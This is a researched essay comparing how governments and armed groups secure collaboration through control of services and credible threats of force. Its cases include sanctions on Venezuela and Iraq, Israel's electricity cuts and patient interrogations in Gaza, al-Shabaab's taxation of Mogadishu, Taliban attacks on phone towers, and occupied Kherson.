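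Force also made the financial control possible. A government with its own oil wells can try to sell to someone else, and Maduro had sold to China for years through tankers that hid their movements. Because the American navy was seizing such tankers, Rodríguez had few other ways to get paid.

Control of the oil money probably matters more for what came after the raid. A raid can remove a president, but it is no way to supervise a finance ministry's spending every month. To do that, an occupying power would need officials in Caracas and soldiers to guard them. The State Department can do it from Washington by approving or refusing spending requests. But no one knows how long Rodríguez would keep submitting those requests if she stopped fearing another raid. Iraq is some evidence that such an arrangement can outlast an occupation, though Iraq's leaders have come to value the account for their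 own reasons.

### How often sanctions work

Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues (2007) wrote the standard study of how often economic pressure changes a government's behaviour, *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*. They score each case from 1 to 4 for how far the sanctioning country got what it wanted, and from 1 to 4 for how much the sanctions contributed. They multiply the scores and count 9 or more as a success. In the 1990 edition, 40 of 115 cases since 1914 were successes, or about a third. The third edition has 174 case studies and a similar overall success rate, but about half of the attempts to obtain modest policy changes succeeded.

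In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, Pape (1997) re-examined the 40 successes and accepted only five. He concluded that direct or indirect force had settled 18 of them. He found no evidence in another eight that the target had made the concessions demanded. He judged that six were not cases of economic sanctions and that three were too unclear to classify. By his count, the success rate is just over 4%.

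Much of the gap arises because the two sides asked different questions. Pape asked whether sanctions could achieve a political goal by themselves, so he credited them only if no other explanation was more credible. Kimberly Ann Elliott, one of Hufbauer's co-authors, replied that their study had asked whether sanctions contributed to the result. Pape defended his original findings in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work* (1998). Baldwin, another scholar of economic pressure, examined whether the two sides were simply talking about different things. The two sides also disagreed about facts, such as whether some targets had conceded anything.

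Venezuela would probably count as a success under Hufbauer's scoring but as a case of force under Pape's. Maliki's withdrawal is harder to classify. The alliance did what Washington demanded after the threat, but the war and Maliki's unpopularity are serious alternative explanations. Pape's stricter test is more relevant to an actor without an army, and neither case clearly passes it.

A more recent research summary by CNAS (2019), another Washington think tank, puts the rate of some meaningful change in behaviour at about 40% after conventional trade and financial sanctions and about 20% after most targeted sanctions. Such figures may understate how useful threats are, because when a government gives in to a private warning, no sanctions are imposed and the case is not counted. The warnings to Baghdad were threats of this kind, and the public learned of them only because officials talked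 to reporters.

### Leaders and the people they govern

Pape thinks sanctions usually fail because nationalism makes people willing to suffer, states find substitutes, and rulers shift the hardship onto their opponents. Iraq's leaders are less able to shift it, because they depend on the oil revenue under threat to employ and reward their supporters. Khazali dismissed American sanctions on him personally in 2019 as unserious, but he was willing to discuss giving up a senior parliamentary post once the state's dollars were at risk. Renad Mansour of Chatham House told Reuters that armed groups took this threat seriously because they increasingly benefited from jobs in the bureaucracy.

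Washington needed only a few people to comply, such as party leaders, central bankers and an interim president, who could do what it wanted by withdrawing a candidate or submitting a budget. It asked almost nothing of ordinary Iraqis or Venezuelans. Economic pressure can also work by making the public angry enough to force its government to give in. But when the new checks weakened the dinar in early 2023, Iraqis protested outside the central bank about the exchange rate, not to demand that their government cut off Iran.

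## Electricity, telecoms and permits in Gaza, 2005 to 2023

Israel and the Palestinian Authority reduced Gaza's electricity to weaken Hamas, the Islamist group that governed the territory. This put pressure on the whole population, whereas Washington wanted decisions from a few Iraqi and Venezuelan leaders. Dozens of patients also said that Israeli intelligence officers had asked them to inform in return for permission to leave for treatment. Because Israel had no garrison in Gaza between September 2005 and October 2023, and Hamas policed the streets from 2007, anyone who collaborated with the side that controlled the services had to live among people who could kill them for it.

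### Who controlled what

Israel captured the Gaza Strip in 1967 and ran it through a military government. By 12 September 2005 it had removed its settlers and soldiers. Hamas won the Palestinian elections of 2006, and in June 2007 it drove out the forces of Fatah, the party of Palestinian president Mahmoud Abbas. Abbas's Palestinian Authority (PA), based in the West Bank, kept paying for the electricity Israel supplied to Gaza and for tens of thousands of salaries there.

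Hamas's interior ministry commanded more than 12,000 police and security men, according to Amnesty International's *Strangling Necks*, in a territory of about 140 square miles. Kalyvas describes German forces in the occupied Soviet Union that had far fewer men for an area about 300 times as large.

Israel controlled Gaza's airspace, its coast and every land crossing except Rafah, on the Egyptian border. It also controlled the population registry, and so decided who could hold a valid identity card. Gazans used Israeli shekels, and their banks needed Israel's permission to bring in banknotes. Phone and internet traffic to the outside world ran through Israel, which had not released the frequencies for anything faster than 2G mobile service. Control of services was never Israel's only means of pressure. It bombed Gaza repeatedly and, in 2008–09 and 2014, sent in troops for weeks at a time before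 withdrawing them.

Gaza's electricity came from Israel, Egypt and its one power plant, which ran on imported fuel. An Israeli airstrike on the plant in June 2006 began a shortage that was still going on nine years later, according to *The Humanitarian Impact of Gaza's Electricity and Fuel Crisis* (2015), a fact sheet from OCHA, the UN's humanitarian office. The figures below, in megawatts, are from OCHA's *The Humanitarian Impact of the Internal Palestinian Divide on the Gaza Strip* (2017) and OCHA (2021). Demand in 2017 was about 450 megawatts.

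| Date | Israel | Power plant | Egypt | Hours of electricity a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2017, until mid-April | 120 | 60 | 30 | 8–12 |
| Mid-April to mid-June 2017 | 120 | 0 | 30 | 4–6 |
| 22 June 2017 | 72 | 60 | 20 | 4–6 |
| Before the fighting of May 2021 | 120 | 70 | 0 | 16 |
| 20 May 2021 | 48 | 45 | 0 | 5 |

Governments and lawyers disagree about whether Israel still occupied Gaza in these years. Israel's Defence Ministry says the occupation ended at midnight on 12 September 2005. Amnesty International, like most international bodies, says it continued because Israel kept effective control of the borders and airspace. *In Reluctant Defense of the Law of Occupation* (Opinio Juris, 2012), by the director of the Israeli human rights group Gisha, took the middle position that Israel had an occupier's duties in the spheres it still controlled. Al-Haq, a Palestinian group, replied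 that Israel remained the occupying power. In July 2024 the International Court of Justice came close to Gisha's view, advising that Israel's obligations had stayed in proportion to its effective control. This dispute is about what Israel owed Gazans. Hamas controlled Gaza by Kalyvas's definition, which depends on who can move about safely day and night.

### The fuel and electricity cuts of 2007 and 2008

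In the summer of 2007 Israel used the crossings to impose a blockade, which B'Tselem, an Israeli human rights group, blames for Gaza's economic collapse. On 19 September, after rocket fire on southern Israeli towns, the Israeli cabinet declared Gaza a "hostile entity" and decided to reduce its fuel and electricity supplies as well.

Ten Israeli and Palestinian human rights organisations asked Israel's High Court to stop the cuts. The judges first let the fuel cuts go ahead but told the government to explain its plan for electricity, according to the Mail & Guardian. They rejected the petition on 30 January 2008, in *Ahmed v. Prime Minister*. They held that Israel no longer had a general duty to look after Gazans' welfare and need not supply unlimited fuel and power, some of which armed groups used to attack Israelis. But it had to supply enough for civilians' essential humanitarian needs,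 so it could ration Gaza's power but not cut it off altogether. The judges derived this duty from the laws of war, from Israel's control of the crossings, and from the dependence on Israeli electricity that decades of military rule had created.

Rationing did serious harm. A submission in the UK Parliament's *Select Committee on International Development Written Evidence* said that about 30% of Gazans had no running water and that 40–50 million litres of sewage were flowing into the sea every day.

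Hamas briefly got round the blockade. On 23 January 2008 militants blew open the wall along the Egyptian border, and for more than a week hundreds of thousands of Gazans crossed to buy food, fuel and medicine. In polls reported in the Palestinian Center for Policy and Survey Research's *Palestinian Public Opinion Poll No.27* (2008), which covered the West Bank as well as Gaza, the share who would vote for Hamas rose from 31% in December 2007 to 34% during the breach and 35% in March. Support for its leader in Gaza, Ismail Haniyeh, in a presidential race against Abbas rose from 37% to 43% and then 47%. The pollsters thought the breach had made Hamas look capable of breaking the siege, and that an Israeli incursion in early March, which killed more than 130 Palestinians, had made it look like a victim.

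The gain did not last, and Haniyeh was back at 39% later in 2008, according to the Palestinian Center for Policy and Survey Research. The polls can't separate the effect of blackouts from that of other events that winter, but they show no sign that blackouts turned people against Hamas.

Hamas made one concession, a six-month truce that it agreed to through Egyptian mediators in June 2008 in return for an easing of the blockade. Israel's raids and airstrikes presumably also pushed it to agree. Rocket fire fell sharply and stayed low until November. The truce left Hamas in power, and Hamas could enforce it only because it controlled the streets and could restrain smaller armed groups.

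### The Palestinian Authority's cuts of 2017

In 2017 Abbas asked for a reduction in Gaza's electricity supply. In March Hamas had set up an administrative committee, in effect a government for Gaza separate from his. The PA cut the pay of its 62,000 employees in Gaza by 30–50%, disrupted the referral of more than 1,400 patients for treatment elsewhere, and reduced its payments to Israel for Gaza's power. According to al-Omari (2017), in *The Hamas Announcement*, Abbas's conditions for reversing these measures were that Hamas dissolve the committee, let the PA's government operate in Gaza, and accept elections.

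The Israeli cabinet approved Abbas's request on 11 June, and from 19 June Israel reduced the supply by eight megawatts a day, according to Al Mezan, a human rights group in Gaza. BICOM reported that the PA's energy authority expected Gazans to end up with two or three hours of electricity a day. But on 21 June Egyptian fuel trucks arrived under an agreement with Hamas, and the power plant, idle since April, restarted. It produced about 55 megawatts, slightly more than Israel had cut. According to OCHA's *Protection of Civilians Report* (2017), supply stayed at about four hours a day.

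Egypt wanted a political concession in return for the substitute fuel, and Hamas agreed to let Mohammad Dahlan, an exiled rival of Abbas who had led the PA's crackdown on Hamas in the 1990s, operate in Gaza. This was not the concession Abbas had asked for, and it alarmed him. Even with this fuel, Gazans had very little power. Desalination plants ran at 15% of capacity, and most families had piped water for six to eight hours once every four days.

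On 17 September Hamas dissolved the committee, invited the PA's cabinet to Gaza and said it was willing to discuss elections. Reuters called this a major step towards handing over control. According to the Arab Center Washington DC's *Is Palestinian Reconciliation Viable This Time?*, an agreement in Cairo in October gave the PA control of the crossings. PA staff took up posts there in November. Israel restored 50 megawatts in January 2018.

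Hamas kept its police and armed wing. Giving them up would have left it vulnerable to Fatah, and al-Omari doubted that the armed wing would have obeyed if Hamas's politicians had agreed to do so. The committee was only six months old, so dissolving it mostly restored the situation before March. No elections followed, and in January 2019 the PA withdrew its staff from the Rafah crossing. It's also hard to say how much the blackouts contributed to the concession, because Hamas's new leader in Gaza, Yahya Sinwar, was already repairing relations with Egypt, which mediated the deal and could open or close the crossing.

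Gazans held the cuts against Abbas. In a poll taken at the end of June, 80% of them opposed his decision on electricity (Palestinian Center for Policy and Survey Research, *Widespread public rejection of two PA's decisions*, 2017). The share of Gazans who wanted him to resign rose from 70% in the spring to 75% in that poll. Shikaki's *Palestinian Poll* put it at 80% in September. Hamas's share of the vote in Gaza hardly changed, going from 34% to 35%. Yet 47% of Palestinians in both territories wanted Hamas to accept Abbas's conditions if that would improve life in Gaza, while 38% wanted it to refuse. Evidently, some people wanted Hamas to give in even though they thought no better of Abbas.

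Polls taken under Hamas's rule may understate opposition to it, although 36% of Gazans with a voting intention told interviewers they would vote for Fatah. Protesting in public was much more dangerous than answering a poll, so even Gazans who blamed Hamas for the blackouts had little chance to act on it. In January 2017, before Abbas's measures, thousands of people marched in Jabalia over the power cuts, and Hamas's police fired into the air to disperse them and arrested organisers.

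### Patients at Erez Crossing

From mid-July 2007 Israel let almost nobody out of Gaza except patients and the relatives accompanying them. With Rafah closed, they had to go through Erez Crossing, in the north. *Holding Health to Ransom* (Yaron 2008), a report for the independent group Physicians for Human Rights–Israel, describes the procedure. A Gaza hospital referred the patient, the PA's health ministry agreed to pay, and a Palestinian liaison office sent the application to Israeli officials at Erez. The Shin Bet, Israel's internal security service, had the final say. Refusals rose from 10% of applications in the first half of 2007 to 35% in the first half of 2008.

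More than 30 patients told the organisation similar stories. They arrived at Erez with a permit, soldiers took it away, and an officer in civilian clothes questioned them in an underground room for half an hour to two hours. He asked about the general situation in Gaza, then about relatives, neighbours and their political connections. Officers sometimes copied the numbers from patients' phones. Some officers asked patients outright to become informers, sometimes offering money.

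One man with Hodgkin's lymphoma had an appointment in Tel Aviv for a scan that used short-lived isotopes. He said his interrogator told him that the cancer would soon spread to his brain, and that if he didn't help, he could wait for Rafah to open. Israel let him through ten hours after he arrived, and by then the isotopes had decayed. An officer gave another patient a phone number to call from home, with instructions to report any planned attack and then leave the area.

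The Shin Bet denied that permits depended on applicants giving it information, other than reliable information about their medical condition. It said it questioned applicants to judge how dangerous each one was, and it had grounds for caution. In May 2007 Israel arrested two women at Erez who had obtained genuine permits on false medical grounds. It said they planned to blow themselves up in Tel Aviv and Netanya. The Defence Ministry said that 15,148 people had left Gaza for treatment in 2007, up from 9,520 in 2006, though some of the increase came from patients who would otherwise have gone through Rafah. The two accounts are partly compatible, since an officer can assess a patient and try to recruit him in the same conversation.

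According to IRIN's *ISRAEL-OPT* (2008), 32 patients swore that Israel had stopped them from leaving Gaza because they refused to cooperate. Anyone who agreed had reason to hide it, so outsiders cannot know how many patients became informers or whether they told the Shin Bet anything useful. The accusations continued for years. Traubmann (2012), in *Israel is accused of "blackmailing" patients from Gaza Strip*, reported that the Shin Bet summoned a 43-year-old man for an interview when he needed knee treatment.

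Israel may also have used surveillance to put pressure on people. In September 2014, 43 veterans and reservists of Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit, wrote in an open letter that Israel used private information about Palestinians to recruit collaborators. The army said it had no record of the violations they described. If the letter is accurate, Israel used the panopticon effect to recruit informers, whereas in Syria surveillance partly replaced them.

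Officers at Erez could bargain with the threat of arrest as well as with permits. Soldiers controlled the crossing, and some patients who came for treatment or questioning were taken from there to an Israeli prison. After Israel summoned a man with a brain tumour for questioning, his family told Physicians for Human Rights–Israel that he had died. He was alive, and his brother had lied because he feared that the man would be arrested or would inform on relatives.

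### The killing of suspected informers

A patient who agreed to help Israel could face a death sentence from Hamas's military courts when he went home. Hamas's forces also killed suspects without waiting for the courts, summarily executing at least 23 people during the war of July and August 2014, according to Amnesty International. On 5 August a firing squad shot five prisoners outside Katiba Prison in Gaza City. On 21 August Israeli airstrikes killed three Hamas commanders, and the next morning armed men took 11 inmates from the same prison and shot them at an abandoned police station. They shot six more men in public that day.

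Amnesty International's *Gaza* (2015) notes that at least 16 of the victims had been in custody since before the war, so they could hardly have told Israel where the commanders were that week. One of them, Ibrahim Dabour, had been detained since November 2010 and was still on trial. Several had said in court that interrogators tortured them into confessing, which makes the confessions poor evidence of who had informed. Amnesty could not get its researchers into Gaza, so it relied on a local fieldworker and remote interviews. Hamas called the report biased and its sources dubious, according to Common Sense Wonder's *Hamas* (2015), a blog post that reproduces a news story.

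By killing prisoners, Hamas warned everyone else against informing, but it removed no informers who were still at large. The warning's effect depended on whether people thought the dead men were guilty. Dabour's brother told Amnesty that Gazans were pleased at first because they believed Hamas had caught the men during the fighting, but that the mood changed when they learned some had been in prison for years. Israel could not stop the executions, even though it was bombing Gaza throughout this period.

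In 2010 and 2013, Hamas also ran campaigns that promised leniency to informers who turned themselves in.

### Secrecy in place of shielding

Until it withdrew in 2005, the Israeli army could protect informers inside Gaza. It housed some of them with their families in Dahaniya, a guarded village near the Egyptian border, which it evacuated during the withdrawal. After that, informers who stayed in Gaza had to rely on secrecy. The army could protect them only by moving them out, and they would then be of little use as sources.

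Secrecy can protect one person who makes a phone call, and a few such people can be valuable, as one or two secret collaborators in a hamlet were to the Vietcong. But a neighbourhood can't set up a militia secretly, nor can a policeman secretly disobey orders, because everyone can see what they are doing. No district of Gaza went over to Israel or the PA in the sixteen years before October 2023.

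Fear of Hamas is only part of the explanation. Most Gazans regarded Israel as an enemy and would probably not have joined it openly even if soldiers had protected them. The PA is a better test of how much fear mattered, because it was Palestinian and Fatah had about as many voters in Gaza as Hamas. But the PA could not protect its supporters either. In 2014 Hamas put Fatah members under house arrest and abducted or attacked others, and Amnesty found that it had tortured some of them. In 2017 Abbas could reduce Fatah supporters' electricity and salaries, but he had no police in Gaza to defend anyone who rose against Hamas on his behalf.

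### From rewards to a complete cut-off

Israel also tried rewards. In late 2018 it let in fuel that Qatar had paid for, to help calm protests along the border fence. Some residents soon had up to 16 hours of power a day, compared with as little as four before, according to The Times of Israel's *After years in the dark, Gaza's power woes ease*. From 2021 Israel gave thousands of Gazans permits to work in Israel, where wages were far higher. Hamas stayed out when Israel fought Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group in Gaza, in August 2022 and May 2023. Many Israeli officials concluded that Hamas did not want to risk what Gaza had gained.

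On 7 October 2023 Hamas led an attack on southern Israel that killed about 1,200 people and took about 250 hostages. The fuel and work permits may have contributed to Hamas's earlier restraint, but Hamas had used the calm to prepare for the attack. Mann's term "outward compliance" describes those years fairly well.

Israel's electricity supply to Gaza stopped on 8 October 2023 and Gaza's power plant shut down on 11 October, according to UN data in Dawn. Israel's energy minister, Israel Katz, said Israel would not restore power until the hostages were home. Hamas released four of them that month, while Israel was bombing Gaza heavily, and kept the rest.

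On 24 October Israel dropped leaflets from aircraft to ask Gazans for information about the hostages. It offered money and confidentiality, and said it would try to protect informers and their homes. Israel had no soldiers stationed near those homes. Its ground forces entered Gaza in strength three days later.

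## Taxes and orders from armed groups that hold no ground: al-Shabaab and the Taliban

African Union troops drove al-Shabaab, a Somali Islamist group allied with al-Qaeda, out of Mogadishu in 2011. The Somali government has held the capital ever since, but al-Shabaab still taxes many of the businesses there. It has no garrison in the city and does not run the port, the banks or the phone network. It relies on informers who tell it what people own, and on hidden gunmen and bombers. Israel's position in Gaza was almost the reverse, since Israel controlled the services while Hamas policed the streets.

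Al-Shabaab does hold much of southern Somalia, which it runs from the town of Jilib. Mogadishu is outside this territory but close to it. Trucks carrying imports inland from the city soon reach the group's checkpoints, so a trader who refuses to pay in Mogadishu may lose a cargo on the road.

### How al-Shabaab taxes Mogadishu

The fullest recent account is GI-TOC's *Commerce Under Siege* (2025), for which researchers on organised crime interviewed more than 70 businesspeople, residents and security officials in the city. Al-Shabaab demands 2.5% of a business's wealth every year as zakat, the alms Islam requires, and exempts only the smallest traders, such as street hawkers. It also charges duty on goods that come through the port.

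To set these charges, al-Shabaab needs to know what people own. In Mogadishu a property sale is legal only if a notary documents it, so notaries have the best records of who owns what. GI-TOC identified five who reportedly passed such information to al-Shabaab. A junior city employee told the group about land sales in return for a 5% cut, and port workers handed over cargo manifests. Experts reporting to the UN Security Council in 2020 also found that the group used business registrations. Al-Shabaab has something like the panopticon effect without controlling any hub, because it has recruited people who work at several of them.

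Its finance officials then contact the owner's agent, who may produce documents to dispute the valuation. Estate agents, who have less room to argue, get a phone call from someone who recites the details of their latest deal and names a sum. Drivers who avoid a checkpoint may get a text message fining them twice the original tax or summoning them to a court outside government-held territory, according to Garowe Online's *How complex Al-Shabaab's taxation system in Somalia works*. Ordinary households pay too. Soldier of Fortune carried an account of annual charges of $100 to $300 per house. It described four Mogadishu residents who had paid, including one who had also paid a $120 fine for being late.

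Much of the money travels through the ordinary financial system. UN experts quoted in Garowe Online's *Al-Shabaab expands tax empire in Mogadishu under gov't control* described the mobile money services that carry it as "virtually unregulated". The group also keeps funds in Somali banks, as experts told the UN Security Council in 2021, and invests its surplus in Mogadishu property and businesses. One struggling construction company asked al-Shabaab for a loan of nearly $500,000 and gave up 20% of its profits for six years in return. Its owner chose to collaborate for money, but other owners were forced to. Al-Shabaab made a man with a failing electronics shop sell it for $170,000, then kept him on to run it for about 10% of the profits.

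### The penalty for refusing

The Amniyat, al-Shabaab's intelligence wing, enforces payment by killing owners or destroying their businesses. In June 2018 the group executed six civilians over unpaid taxes and burned 11 vehicles with their cargo. Garowe Online calls such brutality relatively rare but enough to make most commercial transporters pay. The group also gives taxpayers receipts. Bahadur (2022), a former coordinator of the UN's experts on Somalia, used them to study the tax system.

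Callers twice told the owner of the SYL Hotel in Mogadishu to pay $12,500 into a bank account. The hotel stood behind government checkpoints, close to the presidential palace, and its owners apparently felt safe enough to refuse. In March 2024, about a month after the last demand, a suicide bomber and five gunmen attacked the hotel and held out through the night. Al-Shabaab had other reasons to attack a hotel full of officials, and had done so at least four times before, so the refusal may not have been the cause. But other owners could see that the checkpoints had not kept the attackers out.

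Going to the police is also risky because by some estimates a third of the force in Mogadishu may be compromised to some degree. The UK Home Office's *Country policy and information note* (2025) concludes that the Somali state is willing to protect people from al-Shabaab but cannot do so effectively.

### Estimates of the revenue

GI-TOC cites a calculation that al-Shabaab raised $163.8 million in the Islamic year ending in August 2020, including about $56 million, or a third, from Mogadishu. The Hiraal Institute, a Mogadishu think tank, estimated in October 2020 that the group collected at least $15 million a month, more than half of it in the capital. The US Treasury's figure is $100 million a year from all sources, according to Garowe Online's *Al-Shabaab rakes $100 million annually, supports groups outside Somalia*. Garowe Online's *Al-Shabaab Threatens Financial Institutions Over Somalia's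 New 5% Sales Tax* cites a UN estimate of up to $120 million.

Businesses in the government-held southern port of Kismayo also paid al-Shabaab $300 to $600 a month, which could bring in nearly $6 million a year, according to DispatchLIVE's *Somali Islamist insurgents pile up cash, says UN report* (2020). The estimates of the group's total income differ too much to give a reliable figure, but both of those that separate out Mogadishu, which al-Shabaab lost in 2011, put the city's share at a third or more.

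### Businesses caught between two threats

In August 2022 President Hassan Sheikh Mohamud declared "total war" on al-Shabaab. The army and allied clan militias retook parts of central Somalia. The government threatened to revoke the permits of traders who paid the group and to confiscate the property of companies that collaborated with it. In January 2023 the government announced that it had frozen 250 bank accounts and 70 mobile money accounts. It later limited mobile money transfers to $300 a day, according to *Al-Shabaab's tax revenue increases* (Garowe Online).

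The freezes probably caught little money. The attorney general's office claimed in November 2023 that the government had frozen $150 million, but the office's own report six months later put the figure at about $750,000. In one case, $13.7 million had passed through four accounts belonging to a textile importer and its owner. Less than $12 was left when the authorities froze the accounts, so someone may have warned the owner. The government had the legal authority over the payment system that Farrell and Newman consider essential for exploiting a hub. But the country's financial firms reported few suspicious transactions, and the government did little to make them report more.

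The campaign nevertheless led many owners to stop paying al-Shabaab for a while. Some switched off their phones so that its collectors could not reach them, or moved temporarily to Istanbul, Nairobi or Dubai. Then the offensive stalled. In August 2023 al-Shabaab killed as many as 178 soldiers at a recently captured base, and the government's financial campaign also lost momentum. Most firms started paying again. GI-TOC found no case in which the government had carried out its threats against those who paid.

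The government held Mogadishu throughout, so a change of control can't explain why owners stopped paying and then resumed. Their decisions seem to have depended on whether they expected al-Shabaab to survive long enough to punish them. This resembles Kalyvas's credibility route, except that the fighting that changed owners' minds was far from where they lived. The evidence comes from later interviews with anonymous owners, and nobody has published records of their payments.

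The dispute over security cameras was more violent. In late 2023 the national intelligence agency ordered Mogadishu businesses to install them, partly to gather evidence of al-Shabaab's collections. Many traders complied, and al-Shabaab bombed their shops. Explosions in Bakara Market on 6 February 2024 killed at least eight people, and callers claiming to be from the group then warned shopkeepers against cameras. The UN Security Council's *Letter dated 28 November 2025 from the Chair* (2025) reports ten more attacks in October and November 2024. The government could order cameras throughout the market, but they showed which shopkeepers had obeyed, and the government could not protect them all.

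### Somalia in 2025 and 2026

The government warned businesses again in February and July 2025. UN experts found in November that al-Shabaab was still extorting money in Mogadishu. The group had also advanced towards the capital that spring and set up checkpoints on the roads into it, though the army later recovered some of the ground.

The group's income from the city then fell from $12–15 million a month to roughly $5–9 million, according to UN monitors cited in WardheerNews' *UN Report Warns Al-Shabaab Is Adapting Rather Than Retreating* (2026). Even the lower range is at least $60 million a year, more than the $56 million calculated for 2019–20, so the two sets of figures clearly don't measure the same thing. The monitors also reported that several senior explosives and finance officials had died between December 2025 and February 2026, which may have contributed to the fall.

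Violence in Mogadishu declined as well. The EU Agency for Asylum's *General description of the security situation in Somalia* records 354 security incidents and 225 deaths there in the year to March 2026. Fewer attacks could mean that al-Shabaab has become weaker or that fewer people defy it. The first is more likely because its income from the city reportedly fell too, though the UN monitors still thought it had enough money to keep fighting.

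Political conflict may undo some of this progress. allAfrica's *What Al-Shabaab Understands About Somali Authority* (2026) reports that Mohamud refused to leave office when his original term expired in May 2026, and that his troops exchanged fire with opposition forces in the capital on 7 June. In November, army commandos were still trying to stop al-Shabaab from taxing farmers and herders north of Mogadishu, according to allAfrica's *Somali Danab Commandos Launch Security Operations in Middle Shabelle Against Al-Shabaab Extortion* (2026).

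### The Taliban and the phone towers

In February 2008, 13 years before they retook power, the Taliban told Afghanistan's mobile phone companies to switch off their networks at night, because they believed foreign forces were using phone signals to track their fighters. A shutdown also stopped villagers from phoning in reports about the fighters after dark. When the deadline passed, fighters began destroying towers in the south, and companies started to cut their night service there. By October 2011, The New York Times reported, carriers were turning off their towers at night in parts of more than half of Afghanistan's provinces.

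The companies had offices in Kabul and government licences, but their towers stood on hilltops and roadsides that nobody could guard all night. Replacing a tower costs much more than losing a few hours of calls. The Taliban could also look at a phone to check whether a company had obeyed. American forces responded by planning towers inside their own bases, where soldiers could protect them.

Only the companies had to collaborate. Their customers lost service whether or not they supported the Taliban, much as a European bank's decision to obey American sanctions affects a judge who never consented to it. To gain this much control over the network, the Taliban needed men who could reach a tower with explosives, but not engineers or access to the network's computers.

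### What control maps missed

Military maps of Afghanistan assigned each district to the government or the Taliban, or marked it as contested. NATO's count for October 2018 put about 54% of districts under government control or influence and about 12% under the insurgents'. Ashley Jackson's *Life Under the Taliban Shadow Government* (2018) found that the Taliban taxed people and supervised schools and clinics well beyond the areas they were thought to hold. They were also collecting payments on the state electricity company's bills in at least eight of the country's 34 provinces.

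Jackson and three colleagues made a wider criticism of maps of district control in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. A map could show a district as government-controlled because the government held its main town, even if its officials lived elsewhere for safety and Taliban judges and tax collectors ran the villages. The Taliban let government officials work where their services were useful. When the government collapsed in August 2021, many districts changed hands through deals and mediated handovers, and observers who had relied on the maps were surprised.

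Part of this criticism is compatible with Kalyvas's argument. By his definition, the Taliban controlled many of the villages beyond government-held district centres, and the maps were too coarse to show it. It is harder to explain in this way why Taliban courts operated a short drive from Kabul's embassy district, or the finding that people often used Taliban courts before the group had taken their area and kept using them after the government had pushed it out. People used the courts because they were cheap and easy to use, which suggests that a useful service can win an armed group some cooperation before it controls the territory.

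### Rebel government without territory

Most of the classic research treats territorial control as a precondition for rebel government, reasoning that the state can too easily destroy courts and tax offices anywhere else. More recent work has found many exceptions. Reyko Huang's 2016 comparison of rebel groups includes many that built elaborate administrations without holding territory. Alex Waterman found that a separatist group in the Indian state of Assam governed through its social ties and its contacts in government. *Social Control in Civil Wars* (2023), an article by Jentzsch and Steele, uses the term "social networks" for groups that pursue control over people without seeking land.

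The state's conduct may help explain where rebels succeed in governing without control of territory. The IRA in Ireland before independence and the African National Congress under apartheid both set up working institutions in areas that the state dominated. Algeria's Armed Islamic Group tried in the 1990s and failed. Irish nationalists and black South Africans had governments that ignored what they wanted, so they had more reason to use the rebels' institutions and to help conceal them. The Algerian group's institutions were so bad that they reduced support for Islamist rule. Three cases are too few to establish this explanation, and the effect also runs the other way, because successful rebel courts make the state look less responsive.

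Al-Shabaab also benefits from comparison with the government. A trader who pays at one of its checkpoints gets a receipt that is valid at the next, and can appeal to a court. Government soldiers pocket what they collect, so the same trader pays again a few miles further on. Predictable charges probably make people more willing to pay, but they don't explain why a Mogadishu hotelier would pay a group with no checkpoint on the street.

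Even the research on rule without territory usually assumes that some armed rebels remain within reach. It covers places where the state is dominant but hidden cells survive, and does not claim that rebels could govern once every cell was destroyed. Jackson and her colleagues call the ability to use force "the bedrock of armed group control". According to the EUAA, al-Shabaab's ability to tax places where it has no permanent presence depends on how strong government forces are there.

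### Detection and a believable threat

Al-Shabaab offers the people it taxes in Mogadishu little protection from the government, but they hardly need it. The government has rarely punished anyone for paying al-Shabaab, whereas an informer in Gaza faced a firing squad. Al-Shabaab can collect taxes without shielding those who pay partly because the government is a weak enforcer and partly because mobile money transfers are private.

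The demands are also easy to check. Al-Shabaab knows what a business owes and whether the money has arrived, and a Taliban fighter could see when a tower was still working. Either group would find it much harder to tell whether a villager had reported everything he knew. Both groups also got some people to inform, but al-Shabaab paid at least one informer in Mogadishu, so fear was not the only reason people informed.

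Ransomware gangs can detect refusal as easily as al-Shabaab can, yet many of their victims refuse because they have backups. A trader who expects al-Shabaab to kill him for refusing has no comparable option except to leave. An armed group can therefore get people to collaborate well beyond the territory it holds, if it can detect refusal and they believe it will kill them for it.

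## Troops and infrastructure together in occupied southern Ukraine

Al-Shabaab taxes Mogadishu through informers and hidden gunmen, whereas Russia has had soldiers on the streets of southern Ukraine since the first days of its invasion in February 2022. Within months, Russia also controlled the internet, the phone networks and most public payments there. Because the soldiers came first, we can see roughly what control of these services added. Russian troops left the city of Kherson in November 2022, after more than eight months.

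The fullest account of the occupation is the UN's *Human Rights Situation During the Russian Occupation of Territory of Ukraine* (2024), based on 2,319 interviews, some of them with people who had recently left the occupied areas. Russia does not let UN investigators into those areas, and OHCHR, the UN's human rights office, was still asking for access in 2026. People who fled may have suffered more under the occupation, or disliked it more, than those who stayed. Those who stayed cannot speak freely, because soldiers have read the messages on people's phones and treated empty phones as suspicious.

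### Protests in Kherson and the internet cut

Russian troops captured Kherson on 2 March 2022, and crowds with Ukrainian flags soon filled the streets. The soldiers mostly watched at first, then fired into the air, and within a month were arresting both organisers and people who had only attended. One boy they caught leaving a protest told the UN that his interrogators hit him once for every day he had protested. Euromaidan Press' *Abductions and smoke grenades* (2022) reports that the mayor, Ihor Kolykhaiev, had counted more than 100 abductions by early April.

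Russia also looked for local people to front its administration. In March a few pro-Russian politicians formed a "Committee for Peace and Order". The Moscow Times (2022) reported that in late April the Russians installed a former mayor, Volodymyr Saldo, as head of the region and a former KGB agent, Oleksandr Kobets, as mayor after Kolykhaiev refused to cooperate. On 27 April troops broke up a rally with tear gas and stun grenades. The UN knows of no public pro-Ukrainian gathering in the newly occupied areas after April.

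Until then Kherson's internet had run through Ukrainian networks almost without interruption. *Rerouting of Kherson follows familiar gameplan* (Madory, 2022) dates the first citywide cut to 30 April, three days after the rally. Ukraine blamed broken cables and a power failure. The next day a local provider, SkyNet, came back online through Miranda-Media, a company in Russian-occupied Crimea that connects to Russia's state telecoms firm. Ukrainian routes were working again by 4 May and lasted until a second cut on 30 May. Within a few days every network in the city was either offline or using Miranda-Media.

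The protests had therefore stopped before Russia took over the network, so the rerouting cannot explain why they ended. In Berdyansk, a port further east, Russia cut Ukrainian internet and mobile service on 6 March, yet residents were still protesting about two weeks later, according to the Kharkiv Human Rights Protection Group.

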